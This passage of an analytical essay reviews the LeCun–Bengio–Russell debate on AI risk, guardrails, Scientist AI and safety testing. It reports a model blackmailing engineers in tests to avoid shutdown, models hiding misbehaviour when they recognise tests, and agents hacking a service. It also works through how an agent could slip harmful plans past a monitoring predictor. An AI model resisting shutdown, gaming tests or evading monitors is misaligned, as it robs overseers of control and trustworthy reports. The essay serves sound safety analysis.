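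Imagining humanlike behaviour is also different from observing it. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) distinguishes how people perceive AI systems from how the systems behave, and notes that designers now deliberately make systems imitate people. Suppose a company builds a companion program that pleads with users not to close it. A user who thinks the program is frightened is probably projecting, but the program does plead, and its pleading may keep it running.

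### Intelligence on a human scale

In his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, Pinker complained that people treat intelligence as "a kind of wonder stuff that you can have in different amounts". He thought it was a mistake to rank a mouse, a village idiot, Einstein and a future machine on a single scale and assume that whatever ranks higher will be better at everything. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had gone further and called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence has many dimensions.

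Russell replied to Kelly that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. So one side can be at the other's mercy even if it is better at some things. A machine would need to be ahead only in the abilities that matter in a conflict, such as planning, persuasion or writing software. Pinker's charge therefore defeats the inference from "better at some things" to "better at everything", but an argument about loss of control can be made without that inference. Aaronson did not rely on it either, since his sped-up Einstein was a whole working mind with only its speed changed.

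Sceptics can also measure machines by a human standard. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, because intelligence included intuition and imagination. In 1996 the computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in a way he found "extremely human", and in 1997 it won their match by searching through enormous numbers of moves, without any imagination. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "mechanomorphism" for the habit of treating AI as a "mere machine". In Kasparov's case, this meant assuming that a machine without intuition and imagination could not do what people do with them.

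Pinker came close to this mistake when he told Aaronson that current AI was not on the way to a sped-up Einstein, since it does not picture physical situations and manipulate equations as Einstein did. A better guide is his earlier remark in the same exchange that an artificial system can equal or exceed a natural one while working differently, as aeroplanes do. An AI's errors can mislead people in the same way. An adult who could not count the r's in "strawberry" would probably struggle with much else, but Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a language model may receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. They compare this to a perceptual limit, so the failure reveals little about how well the model reasons.

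### Common sense and decency

The worried side in turn accused Mitchell and Brooks of expecting a clever machine to share human decency. Brooks had said that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society for its goals without understanding the trouble it was causing people. Russell replied that the machine might well be aware of the trouble, but if its objective leaves out what people value, their problems "are none of its concern". He compared the machine to a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

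According to Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, the worry is that a superintelligent AI "won't care what we want, not that it won't know". They also reject the story of a machine that carries on with a task and wipes out humanity without realising that anyone would object. In doing so, they concede part of Mitchell's complaint that the superintelligence in Russell's examples was "strangely mechanical". She was right that a machine far better than people at predicting the world would understand a simple request.

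Mitchell did infer decency from intelligence, but this was more than projection because she described how a machine would acquire values. According to Towards Data Science, she expected people to build AIs to deliver value to humans, and so to "socialize" them, with ethics as a by-product. In her 2021 paper *Why AI is harder than we think*, she also doubted that intelligence can be separated from the rest of the organism. Either claim could be true. The reply to Mitchell rules out inferring that a machine would care about people because it understands them, so her case depends on the socializing.

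Mitchell's view also creates a problem for the sceptics. In 2019 she listed emotions, desires and "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy" among the parts of human intelligence that are hard to separate, and she expected something similar of a generally intelligent machine. A machine with a strong sense of self might object to being switched off. If she was right, she could not take comfort, as LeCun did, in machines' lack of human drives.

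### Children, police, corporations and extinct species

Everyone in the dispute compared machines with people at some point, including those who accused others of doing so. Such a comparison is evidence when the machine would share the cause of the human behavior, and projection when the speaker attributes the behavior to the machine without its cause.

LeCun compared correcting a machine's values to raising children and passing laws. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* he explained why those methods work: people learn not to steal because they want to avoid punishment, and behave well because they want social acceptance. But these are evolved human drives, the kind he said machines would not have, and disapproval would not correct a machine that did not mind it. Another commenter, Yuri Barzov, pointed out that children spoiled by rewards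 can grow up to be criminals.

LeCun could avoid this problem because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. That may be a real advantage, but it depends on a difference between machines and children, so the success of parents doesn't support it. His comparison between guardian AIs and police has a similar weakness. Police officers live in the society they protect and usually want it to be safe for their own families, whereas a guardian program would have no such stake unless its designers managed to create one.

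Both sides used corporations as an analogy. Russell's example of fossil-fuel companies is good evidence that an organisation can do harm without malice. The cause is a goal that leaves out other people's interests, and a machine could have such a goal too. The example is weaker evidence that a machine would outwit us, because a company's cleverness comes from its employees.

Other writers used the same comparison against the argument for AI risk. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed what she saw as holes in that argument. She described large, powerful systems that pursue goals, seek power and are not aligned with human goals, yet cause only problems that people can handle. AI Impacts says that if the argument also applies to corporations, somebody needs to explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

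A corporation depends on people, who can resign, leak documents, refuse orders or stop buying. Its goals overlap with ours partly because its owners and workers need air and food. A machine that still depended on human operators and customers would face some of the same restraints, so Grace's comparison would be evidence for expecting manageable trouble. The comparison is much weaker evidence about a machine that did not need people. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that she chose the wrong organisations, since the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. Governments have a worse record, including two world wars and thousands of nuclear weapons, though they too have always needed people to carry out their orders.

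The rainforest species in Tegmark's comparison died out because people wanted the land for something else, were far more powerful than the animals, and gave little weight to the animals' survival. None of these conditions is unique to primates, so the example is sound evidence that a machine that met all three could destroy us without hating us. The extinctions don't show whether any machine will meet them. Concluding that cleverer beings always displace others would be projecting human motives onto machines, because people cleared forests to feed and enrich themselves, while a machine's need for land or energy would depend on its task.

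LeCun's orangutan example is weaker evidence about machines. Orangutans leave people alone because of their needs and way of life, and a machine might share neither.

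## Which points went unanswered, and what has been said since

By the end of 2023 the debaters had spent nine years on whether machines would want to dominate anyone, and much less time on several questions that matter whatever the answer is. LeCun, Mitchell and the other sceptics had not fully explained:

- how engineers can write safeguards against harms that nobody has foreseen
- what happens if people can't change a bad objective in time
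- why a guardian AI, built to stop other AIs, would itself be safe
- who would stop a careless or malicious builder

Russell, Bengio and Tegmark had left gaps too. They had not established:

- how likely harmful subgoals are in systems as engineers actually train them, since the theorems assume perfect planners
- why a takeover would succeed against people who resisted it
- why gradual testing would not catch the fault first
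- what evidence would lower their concern

LeCun and Bengio have given the fullest answers. Each has proposed a way to build AI that he thinks would be safe, and in 2026 they publicly disagreed about whether a safe AI should have goals.

### LeCun's objective-driven AI

In an interview that AIPressRoom reposted, LeCun said there was no reason to believe that intelligent machines would want to dominate people, and added, "We'll design them not to." His 2019 essay with Zador made a different claim, that machines lacked the drive simply because they had not evolved. The claim in the interview makes safety depend on whether the design works.

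LeCun published his in 2022, in a paper called "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", and he has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop parts of it. It depends on a world model, a program that takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun describes how a machine could plan with one:

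1. People specify the state of the world they want.
2. The machine imagines a sequence of actions and uses the world model to predict the result.
3. It checks how close the result comes to what people asked for.
4. It searches for a better sequence, and acts on the best one it finds.

He adds guardrails, limits that every plan must stay within however well it scores. The 2022 paper also proposes built-in penalties that training can't change, comparable to pain or hunger in an animal, and a trainable part that learns to predict them.

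A guardrail can block a risky plan however large its reward, which LeCun's safeguard terms of 2019 could not do. Suppose the coffee robot loses 100 points for injuring someone and gains 2 points by rushing, which has a 1 per cent chance of causing an injury. The expected penalty is 1 point, so the robot rushes. A guardrail that rejects any plan with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of injury would stop it. But neither the guardrail nor the penalty would stop the robot from locking the kitchen door.

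The world model limits the guardrails in another way, because they can apply only to things it represents. LeCun wants it to ignore details that nobody can predict, as the gas laws predict pressure without following individual molecules. This makes prediction much easier. AMI Labs is developing such models with a method called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). But if a dam's controller has learned to treat the plants in a nearby wetland as irrelevant detail, it can't check whether a plan would kill them.

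### Unforeseen harms and late corrections

In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, the interviewer asked LeCun about a hedge fund's program that maximises returns in a way its programmer had not anticipated, by buying a lot of food and then destroying the rest of the world's supply. LeCun answered that society already has checks and balances. Most companies only maximise profits, he said, and rules and laws stop them from wrecking the economy. This is a reasonable answer for harms that build up slowly enough for somebody to step in. It is weaker for the food example, because the law would punish the fund only after the food was gone.

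The AI researcher Yejin Choi gave a different answer on a panel with Bengio at Davos in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026). She thought a machine should learn human norms from the start, weigh many values against each other as people do instead of pursuing one reward, and consult when the right choice was unclear. Bengio asked what would happen if the machine understood human values but had "optimized something that is not quite what we want". Pinker and Russell had argued about much the same thing in 2020. Consulting helps with unforeseen cases if the machine can tell that a case is unclear.

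Designers could also try one general rule in place of a long list, such as never interfering with anyone who wants to switch the machine off or change its goal. That would rule out locking the kitchen door even if no designer had thought of doors. It would also help when people need to change an objective quickly, since the machine could not resist. But somebody has to define "interfering". A robot that persuades its owner not to replace it might be breaking the rule, or might just be answering a question honestly.

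LeCun's main answer about timing is that people will have plenty of time. In Delhi in February 2026, he repeated that human-level AI would arrive gradually. People would manage intelligent machines as leaders manage their staff, and the machines would "do our bidding" even if they were smarter, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). Gradual progress would give people more chances to notice a bad objective, but it would not make them act on what they noticed. Facebook took about two years to partly fix a ranking formula, even though the system did not resist being changed.

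Steven Byrnes objects that the design would produce machines with no regard for people. He bases this objection on a longer post, which he links to in *Munk AI debate*. The title of that post includes the claim that LeCun's 2022 paper "has an unsolved technical alignment problem".

Byrnes's objection is worth taking seriously partly because the design resembles Russell's coffee robot more closely than a chatbot does. It has an explicit goal, a model of the world that could include its own off switch, and a procedure that searches for plans. Under those conditions, protecting itself could be useful, so a great deal depends on the guardrails. LeCun partly accepts this. According to The Decoder, he said in a debate with the physicist Adam Brown that machines would one day have a form of morality, and that its alignment would depend on how people define the goals and guardrails. Russell would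 agree with that, but he and LeCun differ over whether people can define the goals and guardrails well enough.

### Guardians and bad builders

LeCun had suggested a guardian AI before the 2019 Facebook thread. Muehlhauser quotes an earlier, half-joking version in which a narrow AI exists only to destroy a malevolent general one. There LeCun argued, as he did not in 2019, that the guardian would have an advantage because the malevolent machine has to spend some of its resources on taking over the world, while the guardian can devote everything to the fight. If each has 100 computers and the malevolent machine needs 40 for its takeover, the guardian has 100 against 60. This argument assumes that the guardian knows which machine to attack and that the side with more computing power wins.

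The argument also depends on the assumption that the guardian is safe. If engineers build it to the same objective-driven design, its guardrails could fail in the same way, so it is not a separate line of defence. It would still be useful against somebody who deliberately left the guardrails out.

LeCun has said less about people who mean harm. He told Griffiths in 2023 that nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines "except if you have bad intentions". Bengio had asked about such people, and about careless ones, in 2019. Bengio's own answer at Davos was that governments would have to act. He supported open release of current systems, but said open release might become dangerous once AI was powerful enough to use as a weapon, and compared it to publishing the DNA sequence of a deadly virus. He suggested that the most powerful systems might need international agreements like the nuclear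 treaties.

Nuclear treaties work partly because inspectors can find enrichment plants. The data centres that train the largest models are also hard to hide, but a finished model is easy to copy. LeCun told Manyika that safety could be a reason to publish less of the work close to deployment, but that anyone who chose secrecy would progress more slowly. He describes that drawback fairly, but he still relies on the police, the law and the better-funded good people he spoke of in 2023 to stop anyone who builds AI with malicious intent.

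### Bengio's predictor without goals

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to predict what is true and have no preference about what happens. At Davos he compared it to the laws of physics, whose predictions are the same whoever benefits from them. Current language models learn largely by imitating what people write, including lies. Bengio wants to keep the same kind of neural network but change the training objective and how engineers prepare the data, so that the system becomes honest "in a probabilistic sense".

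In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) describes how engineers would prepare training data, using one format for verified facts and another for things that people have claimed. If a forum user wrote that vaccines contain microchips, for example, the training text would record only that somebody wrote it. Engineers could then ask for the probability that vaccines contain microchips, rather than the probability that someone on a forum would say so. The "ELK" in the title stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to reveal what it knows. Bengio does not claim to have solved it completely. His system might withhold something it knows, but he argues that it would not lie, so people could trust it when it was confident.

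A predictor like this could serve as a guardian. When an ordinary AI agent that nobody fully trusts proposed an action, the predictor would estimate the chance of that action causing a particular harm, and the system would block it if the chance was too high. The predictor would have no goals to pursue against anyone, which is a better reason to think the guardian would be safe than the one LeCun gave. It might also handle harms nobody had listed, if engineers could ask it about harm in general terms.

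The moderator at Davos, Nicholas Thompson, pointed out that somebody still has to choose how high a risk is too high. Bengio agreed and said that society, not the AI, should choose the threshold, as it does for nuclear plants. The choice is harder for an agent that acts often. Suppose the predictor allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and the agent takes 10,000 actions a day. If every action came close to the limit, there would be a disaster about every 100 days. A lower threshold would be safer, but it would block more harmless actions, especially when the predictor's estimates were uncertain, and companies would then be tempted to raise it.

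Bengio warned in 2019 that a system training against a fixed judge learns to find whatever the judge overrates, and that warning applies here. If the predictor wrongly passes one harmful plan in 100, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that proposes 100 different harmful plans has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Even an honest predictor can make such mistakes. Engineers could limit the number of attempts, or treat a run of rejected plans as a warning about the agent.

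A more basic worry is that a predictor might still have goals. If engineers rewarded it for forecasts that came true, it might do well by predicting a bank run, since publishing the forecast could cause one. Bengio's training target is meant to avoid this. The system should give the probability that the evidence supports, and it should gain nothing if the world later moves towards its answer. It will take experiments to find out whether a very large network trained this way would behave as intended.

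### The 2026 disagreement over goals

Bengio presented these ideas at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, and LeCun rejected "the whole premise" in a post that the blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. As LeCun describes Bengio's view, goals could dangerously bias a system by giving it drives and desires, so AI should make predictions without any goal, as an idealised scientist would. LeCun replied that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He recommended "the exact opposite", building AI that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give it, within guardrails it cannot break.

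LeCun and Bengio were partly using "goal" for different things. Engineers train a weather program to make its forecasts as accurate as possible, so it has an objective in the sense that matters to LeCun. But it doesn't try to make it rain or stop it from raining, and Bengio wants to leave out goals of that kind. The program is still useful, because a farmer can act on the forecast. LeCun's claim is therefore true if a training objective counts as a goal, but false if a goal has to be something the system tries to bring about in the world.

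LeCun has a better argument in his conversation with Manyika, though he did not direct it at Bengio. He said that a system unsure of an action's result should take the action, watch what happens and correct its model, as babies do when they throw toys off a high chair. Scientists also learn by experiment, so a scientist who only predicts is doing only half the job. Bengio could let people choose the experiments, or let a separate agent propose them and have the predictor check each one. But the second option brings back an agent with goals, and the complete system would then look quite like LeCun's. Both would have a planner, a model that predicts the consequences, and a rule that blocks harmful plans. LeCun would build the rule into the planner, whereas Bengio would have a separate system check the plans because he doesn't trust the planner.

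They agreed that large language models are unsafe. LeCun's reason was that the models have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier reassurance about evolution, for the reason Summerfield and colleagues gave in 2025. Bengio similarly told the World Economic Forum that pre-training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, might be one cause of self-preservation in AI systems. If he is right, the behaviour is more like a habit learned from us than like the reasoning of Omohundro's chess robot, which works out that it needs to stay on.

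By October LeCun sounded less troubled by language models. He said in Seoul that engineers can fine-tune them to avoid dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, according to *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026). But he had told Manyika that fine-tuning covers only the common questions, and that there is always "a long tail" of others on which a system that seemed brilliant suddenly looks stupid. Dangerous requests can be in that tail too. He can consistently call the models unsafe and not worry about extinction, because he thinks they are too limited to threaten humanity, but then his reassurance depends more on those limits than on fine-tuning.

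### What the worried side has answered

Bengio thinks newer evidence supports him on harmful subgoals. In a conference talk abstract, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, he says that researchers see more deception and self-preservation as AIs get better at reasoning and planning. In some test scenarios, for example, Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown (Fortune, 2026). Nobody designed it to do that, which counts against LeCun's 2023 claim that dangerous systems would have to be designed that way. But a few test scenarios don't show how often a model would do such things in ordinary use. LeCun blames the incidents of 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, on failures of human oversight. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini,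 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If he is right, the agents had no urge to dominate anyone. But Russell had warned since 2014 about machines that do harm by pursuing the task people set, and LeCun's own plan for making AI safe begins with testing it in a sandbox.

Bengio has given two reasons why gradual testing might miss a fault. At Davos he said that if a system keeps learning after its release, the safety tests it passed may no longer be valid. Choi thought this was a distant problem, because there are limits to how much any system can learn that way. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, lists among Bengio's worries that today's AIs can tell when they are being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 5 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises nine tests in ten, 1,000 tests will produce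 about five failures, and the fault will look ten times rarer than it is. LeCun could fairly reply that five failures are enough to make engineers investigate. Testing fails completely only if the model recognises nearly every test, or if nobody acts on the results.

The worried side has made less progress in explaining why a takeover would succeed. On the Davos panel, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that people are doing "much of the hard work for AIs" by creating systems that suit them, such as financial markets. Like Tegmark's story of companies and armies handing over decisions, this describes how machines could gain influence without a fight. It doesn't explain why people couldn't take that influence back once they noticed, though they might be reluctant to shut down a market that held their savings. Another panellist, the AI researcher Eric Xing, thought anything an AI does in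 the physical world has to pass human checkpoints. Mitchell's argument about layers of institutions is similar, and neither Harari nor Bengio answered it in detail there.

Bengio has at least indicated what would make him less worried. Fortune reported in January 2026 that he had become more optimistic because he saw a technical fix. In April he told 80,000 Hours that if engineers can build honesty into AI, they can get safety. His concern therefore depends on whether a powerful system trained his way stays honest, which people can test. Still, he told Wiblin that "the stakes are so high, we should try multiple approaches".

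In 2023, Griffiths asked LeCun the opposite question, which was what he would need to see to become concerned. LeCun talked about why Hinton had changed his mind but did not name anything that would concern him. Three years later he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His position would be easier to assess if he said which result would change it, such as an objective-driven machine getting around its guardrails in a well-built sandbox.

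### The bet on language models

LeCun made one prediction with a deadline, betting in June 2023 that autoregressive language models would disappear within five years. These models write text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from those before it. He expected their replacements to be easier to control and perhaps able to reason and plan. The bet runs until June 2028, and two-thirds of the time had passed by October 2026.

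LeCun's prediction that language models will disappear looks wrong so far. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (January 2026) said that the models are clearly "here to stay" and that every large technology company now needs to be good at building them. It added that hardly anyone still believes that making them bigger will be enough to produce superintelligence. LeCun could therefore be wrong about the models disappearing and still be right that they will not lead to human-level AI on their own.

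He could also argue about what counts as an LLM. In *Learning Abstractions* he says that some systems are "no longer pure LLMs", because the language model produces many candidate answers and a separate network picks the best. He calls this a primitive form of the search he wants. If the bet was only about language models with nothing added, it looks much better. But an autoregressive model still generates the candidates in these systems, and most people who heard him say "disappear" would not have thought he meant only pure LLMs.

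His account of what the models can do has also changed. In 2023 he said current systems could not reason or plan. By October 2026 he was telling audiences that they excel at coding and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable, but fall short in the physical world. According to The Korea Times, he said that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. These gaps are real, but a machine that writes excellent software could do a lot of damage even if it can't drive.

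In Paris in September 2026, LeCun said again that language models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He expects world models to replace them eventually. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, a godfather who is not afraid* points out that he now competes with the companies he criticises. At another event, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he was optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably through designs other than language models. If he is right, the limits of language models will not protect anyone for long, and safety will depend on whether the guardrails work.
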